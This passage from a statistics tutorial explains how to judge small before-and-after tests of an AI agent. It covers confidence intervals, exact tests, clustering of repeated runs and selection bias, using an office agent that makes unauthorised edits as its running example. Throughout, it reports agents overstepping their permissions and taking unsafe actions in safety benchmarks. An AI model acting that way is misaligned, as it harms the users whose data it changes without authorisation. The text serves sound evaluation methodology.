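| Bayesian, uniform prior | 14.6% to 52.2% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The simulation favored the Bayesian method, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. To see whether this mattered, they repeated the experiment with true rates that were mostly high or mostly low. The Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones, and often did better. The Wilson interval needs no prior, and in the office example it gives nearly the same answers as the Bayesian one. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is fine for tests with thousands of items, but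 they decline to name a number of items above which it becomes safe, because that depends on the case.

### Comparing the two versions directly

The Wilson intervals for the two versions overlap between 14.5% and 23.6%, but this doesn't rule out a significant difference. For the true rates to be equal, at a value in that range, the first test must have come out unluckily high and the second luckily low, and it is less likely that both happened than that either one did. Ian Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, and that intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is statistically significant. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, publishes Wilson intervals for its models with a warning that they don't establish which differences between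 models are significant.

Charts can also mislead in the other direction. Arawjo found that when AI developers draw error bars at all, they mostly draw one standard error on each side, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Drawn this way, the office team's bars would go from 19.8% to 40.2% for the old version and from 0.1% to 9.9% for the new one, and the wide gap between them would make the result look decisive.

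It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The statistician Robert Newcombe published a method in 1998 that builds one from the Wilson limits. To find the lower end, take the distance from the old version's observed rate down to its lower limit (15.5 points) and the distance from the new version's rate up to its upper limit (18.6 points). Then combine them as the sides of a right triangle and subtract the result from the observed fall:

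25 − √(15.5² + 18.6²) = 0.8 points

The upper end, calculated from the opposite distances, is 47.3 points. So the instruction may prevent a failure in anywhere from fewer than 1 to about 47 of every 100 runs.

#### Fisher's exact test

The standard test for comparing two small counts is Fisher's exact test, which can be done by hand here. Seven of the 40 runs failed. If the instruction did nothing, those seven runs would have failed anyway, and chance alone decided how many of them fell under each version. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose 7 runs out of 40. In 77,520 of them, all seven belong to the old version. In another 775,200 (20 ways to choose one run of the new version, times 38,760 ways to choose six of the old), the split is six to one. The probability of a split at least this favourable to the instruction is:

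(77,520 + 775,200) / 18,643,560 = 0.046

This is the one-sided p-value, which counts only results that favour the new version. The two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, and because both versions had 20 runs, it is exactly double, or 0.091. The instruction could have made the agent worse, so the team should report the two-sided value unless it committed to a one-sided test before seeing any results. Only the one-sided value, 0.046, falls below the usual 0.05 threshold, so a team that chooses afterwards will be tempted to report it.

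Many statisticians consider Fisher's test too conservative, meaning that it produces fewer false alarms than its threshold allows and so misses more real improvements. With seven failures in total, the only possible two-sided p-values are 0.008, 0.091, 0.41 and 1, so the result can be significant at 0.05 only if all seven failures come from the same version. If the instruction had no effect, that would happen 0.8% of the time, well below the 5% the team was prepared to accept.

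This happens because Fisher's test treats the total of seven failures as fixed, although nobody set it in advance. Boschloo's test removes that condition. It uses Fisher's p-value to rank how extreme a result is, but covers every pair of counts that two sets of 20 runs could produce. The probability of a result at least as extreme depends on the failure rate that the two versions would share if the instruction did nothing, so the test uses the rate that makes this probability largest. For the office team that rate is about 25%, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.046, half of Fisher's. Barnard's test works in a similar way with a different ranking. Defenders of Fisher's test reply that the total gives almost no information about which version is better, so holding it fixed does no harm.

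Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, chose Boschloo's test for a planned study of when coding agents use the written procedures available to them. They rightly named the test and the comparisons before collecting any data. They calculate that even with this less conservative test, 20 runs per condition would detect a drop from 50% to 25% only about a third of the time.

Two reasonable tests of the office team's 40 runs give p-values of 0.046 and 0.091. A reviewer shouldn't accept or dismiss the instruction based on which test was used, because both results are suggestive but somewhat weak evidence that it helps.

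### The probability that the instruction helped

The team would most like to know how probable it is that the instruction helped. The Bayesian method gives that probability, which a p-value doesn't. With uniform priors, the old version's failure rate follows a Beta(7, 15) distribution and the new version's follows Beta(2, 20). Software estimates the probability by drawing many pairs of rates, one from each distribution, and the new version's rate is lower in 97.8% of the pairs.

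That is the probability of any improvement, however small. The probability that the instruction at least halved the failure rate is about 0.82, which may be more useful to a team deciding whether the instruction is enough on its own.

Both numbers depend on the prior. Independent uniform priors give no weight to the sceptic's main hypothesis, that the instruction did nothing and the two rates are exactly equal. A reviewer who has seen many such instructions might think that half of them have no effect. If the two rates are unrelated and uniform, all 441 possible pairs of counts (0 to 20 failures for each version) are equally probable, so the observed pair has a probability of 1/441, or 0.0023. If the rates are equal, every total from 0 to 40 is equally probable, and a total of seven splits six to one with a probability of 0.042, from Fisher's calculation, so the observed pair has a probability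 of 1/41 × 0.042, or 0.0010.

The observed result is therefore about 2.2 times as probable if the instruction changed something as if it changed nothing. The reviewer's even odds become 2.2 to 1, which is a 69% chance of some change, and the chance that the instruction helped is 0.69 × 0.978, or about 68%. A prior concentrated on realistic improvements would raise that chance, but there is a limit. True rates of exactly 30% and 5% fit the data perfectly, and even they would make the result only about 11 times as probable as the best-fitting shared rate would, which turns even odds into a 91% chance.

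People disagree about whether such priors belong in a test report. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the results depend on the data rather than anyone's expectations, and they warn that an arbitrary prior can introduce bias. That's sensible for a published figure. But a reviewer deciding whether to trust the office team's instruction already has a view about instructions, and stating that view as a number is better than applying it silently after reading "97.8%".

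The two approaches are closely related. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean run to each version. In 1969 the statistician Patricia Altham showed that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with a much more pessimistic prior, which adds one imaginary clean run to the old version and one imaginary failure to the new. With that prior, the probability that the instruction made the agent worse is 0.046, the same as Fisher's one-sided p-value. With uniform priors it is 0.022. The two priors differ by only two imaginary runs, but this roughly doubles the probability because there are only seven real failures.

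### When nothing fails

If none of the 20 runs with the instruction had failed, there would be stronger evidence of an improvement over the old version, which had 6 failures in 20 runs (two-sided Fisher p = 0.020). The result would still be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

If the true failure rate is r, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that 20 clean runs leave plausible is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

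(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

An agent that fails about one run in seven (14%) would complete 20 runs without a failure 5% of the time. The upper limits for 0 of 20 in the table above are slightly higher, around 16%, because those intervals allow 2.5% error at each end, while this calculation puts the whole 5% at one end.

For larger n, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. The rule gives 15% for 20 runs, which is a little too high, and 3% for 100 runs, which is nearly exact. Lee, Lulla and colleagues used the same calculation in reverse. They wanted to be confident that an agent would pick up the relevant procedure at least 95% of the time. This requires ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4, consecutive successes, so they asked for 60 with no misses.

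The seven office scenarios that never failed had 14 clean runs with the instruction, so their true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. To show that the agent makes unauthorised changes in fewer than 0.3% of tasks, the company would need about 1,000 clean runs on scenarios that resemble real tasks.

### Two published results

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool for testing repairs to agents. It records an agent's run, replays it with one tool response altered to imitate a fault, and then repeats the fault with a repair in place. In one type of fault, a tool returns an empty result without an error message, which the agent should treat as missing data, not as a "no". An agent running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B passed 1 of 10 such scenarios with no repair, 4 of 10 with a repair called schema-aware handling, and 7 of 10 with all the repairs together.

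These are three separate set-ups, so each repair needs its own comparison with the unrepaired agent. For 1 pass against 4, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.30. Boschloo's test wouldn't find this 30-point difference significant either, since Lee, Lulla and colleagues calculate that it requires a difference of at least 40 points with 10 runs on each side. For 1 pass against 7, the p-value is 0.020, but the Wilson interval for 7 of 10 is 40% to 89%, so the repaired agent might still fail more often than it passes.

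The number of comparisons also matters. Mazumder and Lia tried four repair set-ups on 12 kinds of fault, which makes 48 comparisons with the unrepaired agent, and with that many a p-value of 0.020 could easily turn up by luck. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, also uses Fisher's test for unpaired counts. Because it includes more than a dozen tests, it treats only p-values below 0.001 as confirmation. The most convincing repair in *AgentCheck* is a simple wrapper that calls a tool again when it times out. It raised the passes from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10 (p = 0.003), and it is obvious why it should work.

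Mazumder and Lia ran the model at temperature 0, so it chose its most probable output each time. When they reran 36 scenarios, every one gave the same pass or fail as before. The improvement from 1 to 4 on these ten scenarios is therefore probably real. The p-value of 0.30 bears on whether it would extend to other scenarios of the same kind, but only if the ten are something like a random sample. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios themselves, and they ask readers to treat the findings on this group of faults as a hypothesis.

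The second result has far more runs and a much smaller effect. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested four models on tool-using tasks with and without various safeguards. A check on the agent's text, which could block it from using a tool, cut the rate of unsafe runs from 10.6% to 8.1%. With 1,600 runs per condition, the p-value was 0.060, which the paper calls borderline.

These figures don't fit together. With 1,600 runs on each side, a fall from 10.6% to 8.1% has a p-value of about 0.015. The rates for single models may explain the mismatch. Rates such as 9.6% and 2.4% are impossible with 400 runs per model, but they exactly match 24 and 6 unsafe runs out of 250, and all the other single-model rates fit 250 runs too. That makes 1,000 runs per condition, with 106 unsafe runs before the change and 81 after, and a p-value of about 0.06. A reviewer who notices a mismatch like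 this should ask for the raw counts before interpreting the results.

If the counts are 106 and 81, the 95% interval for the fall goes from about zero to 5 points, so the check may have done nothing or may have prevented nearly half of the unsafe runs. It is fair to call this result borderline, but wrong to conclude that the check doesn't work. Verma and colleagues also tested a safeguard that inspects each tool call before the agent makes it. It brought the unsafe rate down to 7.7%, with a p-value of 0.027, so it counts as significant while the text check does not. But the two safeguards differ by only 0.4 points, and a direct comparison gave a p-value of 0.744, so the results give no good reason to prefer one to the other.

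With uniform priors, the probability that the text check helped at all is about 97%, nearly the same as for the office team's instruction. But the office team saw a large fall in a few runs, and Verma and colleagues saw a small fall in many runs. So the text check is unlikely to have helped by more than about 5 points, while the instruction could plausibly have helped by anywhere from 1 to 47 points.

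## Handling repeated runs of the same scenario

The office team ran each scenario twice, and before it added the instruction, both runs of a scenario always ended the same way. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 20 runs, they would have landed on both runs of three scenarios only about 3 times in 1,000. Only some scenarios tempt the agent, so the team learned little from running a scenario a second time.

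Agents on public benchmarks show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 88% of problems at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent could solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

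### How much a repeat is worth

Statisticians measure this clustering with the correlation within a scenario, written ρ (rho). It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, running an old scenario again is as informative as running a new one. If ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run.

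Suppose a team runs each scenario m times. If the runs were independent, the variance of the total number of failures in a scenario would be m times the variance of one run. Correlation adds another ρ for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing the new variance by the old one gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of runs, which is how many independent runs would be equally informative. For ten scenarios:

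| ρ | Effective runs, 2 per scenario (20 in all) | Effective runs, 10 per scenario (100 in all) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 52.6 |
| 0.3 | 15.4 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 18.2 |
| 0.75 | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

No number of repeats can raise the effective number above the number of scenarios divided by ρ. With ten scenarios and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 20.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ for models answering questions that require research, mostly with 64 runs per question. It was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, and between about 0.50 and 0.74 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. These results concern right and wrong answers from last year's models, not safety failures, so a team should measure its own ρ and measure it again when the model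 changes. Princeton's reliability study of AI agents found that small models are often at least as consistent from run to run as large ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22.7% on GAIA's 53 easiest questions, with 64 runs per question, or 3,392 runs in total. The textbook formula from the previous section would give a margin of error of ±1.4 points, but Mustahsan and colleagues report ±8.7 points, about six times as wide. With their estimate of ρ, 0.56, the 3,392 runs provide about as much information as 93 independent runs. They also recommend the textbook formula for repeated runs, counting every run separately, but their results table is the better guide.

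Two runs per scenario are too few to estimate ρ well. On the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. The method counts some of the randomness between runs as differences between questions, and this error is largest with few runs. So the perfect agreement in the office team's first 20 runs doesn't mean its ρ is 1.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like the office example, in which agents worked with simulated email, calendars and documents on 24 safety tasks, with five runs of each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took an unsafe action in 23% of runs. If those roughly 120 runs were independent, the confidence interval would be about 15% to 31%. Li and colleagues instead used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks rather than single runs, and got 8% to 40%. Fewer than 30 independent runs would give an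 interval that wide.

The same arithmetic applies when a model grader rates one transcript repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### The same scenarios, or others like them

Clustering makes a result less certain only if the team wants to generalize beyond the scenarios it ran. If the team wants to predict what would happen on the same ten scenarios again, clustering makes the result more certain, because scenarios that always pass or always fail add no randomness.

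In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of 512 runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, leaving 35 with mixed results. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points for one session's score, but the variation within tasks implies only 1.01. The two sessions were close, with 103 and 97 solved runs. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues also fit this pattern. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the textbook formula predicts 2.1.

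In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compares the first situation to a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. A company might be in that situation if its agent did the same ten jobs every night. The office team wrote its scenarios to represent many others, so it has to account for the role of chance in which ones it wrote.

### Miller's formulas

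Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind the Anthropic post on model evaluations, brought a standard error for clustered data from the social sciences to language-model tests. For each run, take the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and subtract the overall failure rate, which gives the run's residual. Then:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + S / N²)

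Here N is the number of runs, and S is the sum of the products of the two runs' residuals over all ordered pairs of different runs of the same scenario. If runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

A shorter way to calculate this standard error by hand is to add up the residuals in each scenario, square each total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by N, the number of runs. Before the instruction, the office agent's failure rate was 0.3, so the residuals total 1.4 in each scenario that failed twice and −0.6 in each that passed twice. The standard error is √(3 × 1.96 + 7 × 0.36) / 20, or 14.5 points, while the ordinary formula gives 10.2. Ten independent runs would also give 14.5, because the second runs only repeated the results of the first.

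Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on tests where several questions share a source. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

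To compare two versions on the same scenarios, Miller applies the formula to the differences between them. This is a paired comparison, and it removes the variation that both versions share because some scenarios are harder than others:

variance of the difference = variance of old + variance of new − 2 × covariance

The office agent's failure rate fell by 100 points in two scenarios, 50 points in one and 0 in seven, an average of 25 points. The clustered standard error of that average is 15.2 points without pairing and 12.7 with it. With pairing, the 95% interval is 25 ± 25.0 points, or from about 0 to 50.

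Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula needs many scenarios to work well. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals also miss the true rate too often when data are scarce. The usual small-sample correction divides by nine instead of ten when estimating the variance and replaces 1.96 with 2.26. This widens the interval, which then runs from 5 points worse to 55 points better.

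### Tests that keep each scenario together

A permutation test avoids these approximations. If the instruction had no effect, the old and new results for each scenario could just as easily have been swapped, so an improvement of 2 failures could have been a worsening of 2. The office team's improvements were 2, 2 and 1, with no change in the other seven scenarios. Giving each of the three a plus or minus sign makes eight equally likely combinations, and only one adds up to 5 or more. The one-sided p-value of this sign-flip test is therefore 1/8, or 0.125, compared with 0.046 from Fisher's test, which ignored the scenarios. The two-sided value is 0.25.

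If only three scenarios ever produce failures, the one-sided p-value can't go below 0.125, even with a thousand runs of each. Getting below 0.05 requires at least five scenarios to change. If exactly five change and all improve, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031.

The team can also shuffle individual runs within each scenario instead of swapping whole scenarios. "Clearing out old invoices" and "Correcting a supplier's details" each had two failures in four runs. If the instruction did nothing, then in each scenario both failures would land on the old version one time in six. "Merging duplicate customer entries" had three failures in four runs, and two of them would land on the old version half the time. The chance of all three results together is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/72, or about 0.014.

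The p-value of 0.014 is fairly strong evidence that failures fell on these ten scenarios, provided nothing else linked the runs of each version, such as a model update between the two sets of runs. The p-value of 0.125 is weak evidence that failures would fall on other scenarios of the same kind, which is what the team cares about. Neither p-value is adjusted for the team having picked the best of five wordings.

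#### McNemar's exact test

If the team runs each scenario only once per version, the sign-flip test becomes McNemar's exact test. The test ignores scenarios where both versions pass or both fail. If the instruction did nothing, each remaining scenario is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Suppose eight scenarios improve and one gets worse. The chance of eight or more heads in nine tosses is (9 + 1)/512, so the one-sided p-value is 0.020 and the two-sided value is 0.039. These values are the same whether the team ran 20 scenarios or 200 to find those nine.

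Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, used this kind of test on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and place it in a marked area. One version used Meta's Llama 3 to plan the movements, and the other used a fixed script. Joy ran both through the same 75 episodes, most of which included a deliberate fault, such as a slipping grip. The script succeeded in 48 and the language model in 33. Their results differed in 15 episodes, and the script succeeded in all 15. The exact two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006. Joy reports 0.0003 from an approximation.

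All 15 of those episodes had the same fault, which corrupts the text of the plan. The scripted planner doesn't write its plan as text, so the fault couldn't affect it. The two versions had the same outcome in each of the other 60 episodes. The 20-point gap therefore depends on how many corrupted-text episodes Joy chose to include. If half the episodes had been this type, the gap would have been 50 points.

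The tiny p-value comes from counting 15 episodes as separate evidence, but they are closer to one finding repeated 15 times. If we treat each of the six conditions (four faults, one combination of faults and one set of normal episodes) as a single unit, only one differs, and the sign-flip test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/2. Joy rightly presents the breakdown by fault as the paper's main result.

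### More scenarios or more repeats

The variance of an average failure rate has two parts, as Mustahsan and colleagues set out:

variance = (variance between scenarios) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × m)

With n scenarios and m runs of each, the total number of runs is n × m. If that total is fixed, the part of the average result's variance that comes from differences between runs of the same scenario is fixed too, and only more scenarios can reduce the part that comes from differences between scenarios. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.5, 20 runs are worth 20 independent runs when they cover 20 scenarios, about 13 when they cover ten, and about 7 when they cover four. A team whose only expense is runs should therefore use every distinct scenario it has before repeating any.

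But somebody has to write the scenarios. If a new scenario costs as much to write and check as c runs, the number of runs per scenario that gives the most precision for the money is:

m = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If a scenario costs as much as nine runs, the best number is three when ρ is 0.5 and one when ρ is 0.9.

For a before-and-after comparison, the relevant ρ is that of the paired differences, as calculated in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) for a test of AI code editing. This ρ can be much lower than the ρ for one version's results, because pairing cancels the difficulty that both versions share. Sida Wang found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from rerunning a model usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rerun noise was at least about twice as large, so ρ was at most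 about 0.2. For two versions trained from the same starting point and tested on software problems, it was about six times as large, which makes ρ about 0.03. At that value, ten runs of each of ten scenarios give about as much information as 80 independent runs, so repeats are nearly as good as new scenarios.

The office data look quite different. Their paired differences give a ρ of about 0.76, though ten scenarios with two runs each allow only a rough estimate. A ρ this high is to be expected when a team writes an instruction to stop particular failures, because the instruction may help a lot in a few scenarios and not at all in the rest. General training is more likely to shift results a little everywhere, so repeats should be more useful there.

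A team that doesn't know its ρ can run every scenario once and repeat a random subset to see how often runs agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks, with one run of each task and a second run of 220 chosen at random. The team should average within each task before averaging across tasks, so that repeated tasks don't count double.

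Repeats are also worth running when one scenario matters in itself. With the instruction, the agent still failed one of its two runs of "Merging duplicate customer entries". The Wilson interval for 1 of 2 is 9% to 91%, so the team would need more runs of this scenario, rather than new scenarios, to learn whether the agent now damages customer entries often or rarely.

If the team wants to find failures rather than measure a rate, it can concentrate its repeats on the scenarios that look dangerous. Maji (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios. One method chose each run by how harmful a failure would be and how likely it seemed. It found 86% of the failures, weighted by harm, that a perfect chooser could have found in 50 runs. Spreading the runs evenly found 25%. A failure rate calculated from concentrated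 runs would be far too high, so it isn't comparable with the rate from an ordinary test.

Some teams run each scenario only once, with the model's temperature set to 0 to make its output repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that their agents' scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, in some cases at least as much as before. In a simpler set-up than the one described earlier, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of problems at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at its normal temperature. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since it can change the behaviour the team meant to measure. The office team should test the agent at the temperature its customers will use.

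New scenarios add less information when they resemble the old ones, for the same reason that repeated runs do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves a version of this for whole benchmarks. Even infinitely many tasks from one benchmark can't remove the uncertainty about how models would rank on another, so it is better to spread the same number of tasks over several benchmarks. The office team would probably learn more from ten scenarios, two each on invoices, calendars, contracts, payroll and email, than from ten about customer entries.

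### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical Bayesian model can handle repeats, pairs and families of scenarios together. In this model, each scenario has its own failure rate, and these rates come from a common distribution estimated from the same data.

The simplest example is the Beta-Binomial model. Each scenario's rate is drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p and concentration κ (kappa), and the runs of that scenario are independent given that rate. When κ is high, scenarios have similar rates. When it is low, most scenarios nearly always pass or nearly always fail. The correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ = 1/(κ + 1), so κ = 1 gives ρ = 0.5.

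If p is 0.3 and κ is 1, the estimated failure rate is (0.3 + 2)/(1 + 2), or 77%, for a scenario that failed both runs, and 0.3/(1 + 2), or 10%, for one that passed both. These estimates are closer to the average than the raw rates of 100% and 0%, which is sensible after only two runs. With more runs, a scenario's estimate would move closer to its own raw rate.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), Buran and Čadek found that agents' results vary more across repeated runs than they would if the runs were independent, even after accounting for task difficulty. They started with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding a Beta-Binomial component with a single parameter κ made the model fit much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that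 use tools. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. A reviewer of a before-and-after test should likewise expect the better version usually to stay ahead, but by a less certain margin.

For the office agent, the model would give each scenario a failure rate without the instruction and let the instruction change that rate by an amount that varies by scenario. The average change estimates how much the instruction would help on similar scenarios, and the spread of the changes shows how much that benefit would vary. With failures in only three scenarios, the results will depend heavily on the prior for that spread, so the team should report them for several priors.

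These models can also handle families of scenarios that nobody has labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Llewellyn and Gray grouped test prompts with similar meanings, based on language models' numerical representations of the text, and used a hierarchical model to account for the dependence within each group. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error of their estimates by 4% to 73%.

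## Estimating how much tuning on the test scenarios inflated the gain

The team wrote the instruction because the first test went badly. It wrote five wordings after reading transcripts of the same scenarios it then used to score them, and it kept the best one. Each of these choices can make a useless instruction look good. The p-values so far account for none of them, because they are calculated as if the team had written one wording and tested it once.

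### Acting after a bad result

If the agent had failed only 2 of its first 20 runs, the team might never have written an instruction. Suppose the true failure rate is 15%. A test of 20 runs will average 3 failures, but about 7% of such tests will have 6 or more. A company that tests 15 agents like this should expect one to look that bad, and will try to fix that one. Even if the fix does nothing, the next test will average 3 failures, so the failure rate will seem to have halved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

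Road engineers know this problem well because they choose which sites to treat by looking at accident records. In Ontario, 374 one-kilometre sections of highway had four accidents each in one year and averaged 2.4 the next, a fall of 41%. The authorities may have improved a few of these sections, but that can't explain why the 12,859 sections with no accidents in the first year averaged 0.4 in the second. The US Federal Highway Administration warns that a simple before-and-after comparison is likely to overestimate the effect of a treatment at sites chosen by their accident records.

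Elvik (1997) reviewed evaluations of treatments at accident blackspots and found that the more confounding factors a study accounted for, the smaller the reduction it found. Studies that allowed for both regression to the mean and accidents moving to neighbouring sites found no net reduction. But some treatments do work. A British trial of yellow bars painted across the approaches to roundabouts included untreated sites for comparison and found 57% fewer accidents of the relevant kind. Comparing the treated sites only with their own past gives reductions of 64% to 76%, depending on the sites included.

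A longer record before the treatment reduces this bias. On rural roads in Israel, sections chosen for having at least one accident in a single year had 40% fewer accidents the next year, while sections chosen on a six-year average had 14% fewer. The office team can get a longer record by running the old version again. Rerunning it alongside the new version, as advised earlier to protect against model updates, also removes the bias if the rerun replaces the original 6 of 20 as the baseline.

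The office agent's failure count may not fall very far toward its average in a rerun of the same ten scenarios, because both runs of a scenario always ended the same way. Under the Beta-Binomial model from the previous section, with an average failure rate of 15% and κ = 1, the three scenarios that failed twice have an estimated failure rate of 72% each, and the other seven have 5% each. With two runs per scenario, the old version would average 5 failures on the same ten scenarios and 3 on ten new ones.

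### Keeping the best of five wordings

Suppose the true failure rate is 30% and none of the five wordings has any effect. Each wording will average 6 failures in 20 runs, but the team keeps the lowest of the five results. If the runs are independent, the lowest count will be 3 or fewer 43% of the time, 2 or fewer 17% of the time, and 1 or fewer 4% of the time. It will average 3.7, so on average the team will report that a useless instruction prevented more than a third of failures.

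The two biases add up. If the true failure rate is 15% and the first test overstated it by chance, the best of five wordings that have no effect will have at most 1 failure 62% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to adjust for this. It multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. It remains valid when the candidates' results are correlated, though it may then be too strict. The p-value of 0.014 for a fall in failures on the ten scenarios becomes 0.07. The p-value of 0.125 for a fall on similar scenarios becomes 0.63, which is no evidence of a fall.

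James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate. If three options all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the highest estimate then belongs to the best option more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed a simulation error that had made the curse seem to weaken too quickly. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as they first published, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. So it is still sensible for the office team to keep the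 wording with the fewest failures, but it shouldn't report that wording's score as an estimate of how well it works.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior for how good the options are likely to be and pull each estimate towards it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year after theirs also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which the previous section describes.

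### Fixes that work only on the test scenarios

Testing a single wording and rerunning the old version would remove both biases, but the instruction might still work only on these ten scenarios.

Tuning on the test scenarios can account for much of a gain. Several research groups have searched automatically for changes to a harness, the software and prompts around a model, that raise its score on a set of tasks. Ding and colleagues (2026) examined 21 cases where such a search had produced a significant gain on the tasks it used, and attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting. That figure comes from the review of earlier work in Xu and Chen's *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026).

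In an extreme example, Xu and Chen used GEPA, a program that improves instructions by having a model study its mistakes and rewrite the instructions, to find harnesses for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on a test about the biology of ageing. Accuracy rose from 20% to about 54% on questions that GEPA hadn't used. But always giving the test's most common answer would also have scored 54%, and on the questions about mortality, the model now answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. The unused questions didn't expose the problem because they came from the same source and had the same skewed mix of answers.

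The office scenarios are also skewed, because every one tempts the agent to overreach. An instruction that stopped the agent from editing anything would score perfectly on them and on any new scenarios written the same way.

### How large the bias is in practice

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a score on reused test items overstates progress. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang scored all four on a selection set, kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, and reused the set in the next round. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77)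 and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

Their model of the process divides each rewrite's measured gain into three parts: its true gain, an error that all four rewrites share because they compete against the same current instruction on the same questions, and an error of its own. The shared error doesn't affect which rewrite wins, so what matters for the choice is how far the rewrites' scores differ from each other, and how much of that difference is real. Hu and Tang express this as a shrinkage factor:

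shrinkage factor = variance from real differences / (variance from real differences + variance from noise)

If the factor is 0.4 and the winner scored 10 points above the average of the four, its true advantage over that average is probably about 4 points. The expected overstatement is:

(1 − shrinkage factor) × standard deviation of the scores × best-of-K constant

The best-of-K constant is how far, on average, the highest of K random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

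With a selection set of 16 questions, the winner's true advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The model predicted this share to within about 6 percentage points on average. The bias was large partly because few rewrites were real improvements. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements, and the average later rewrite made the instruction worse.

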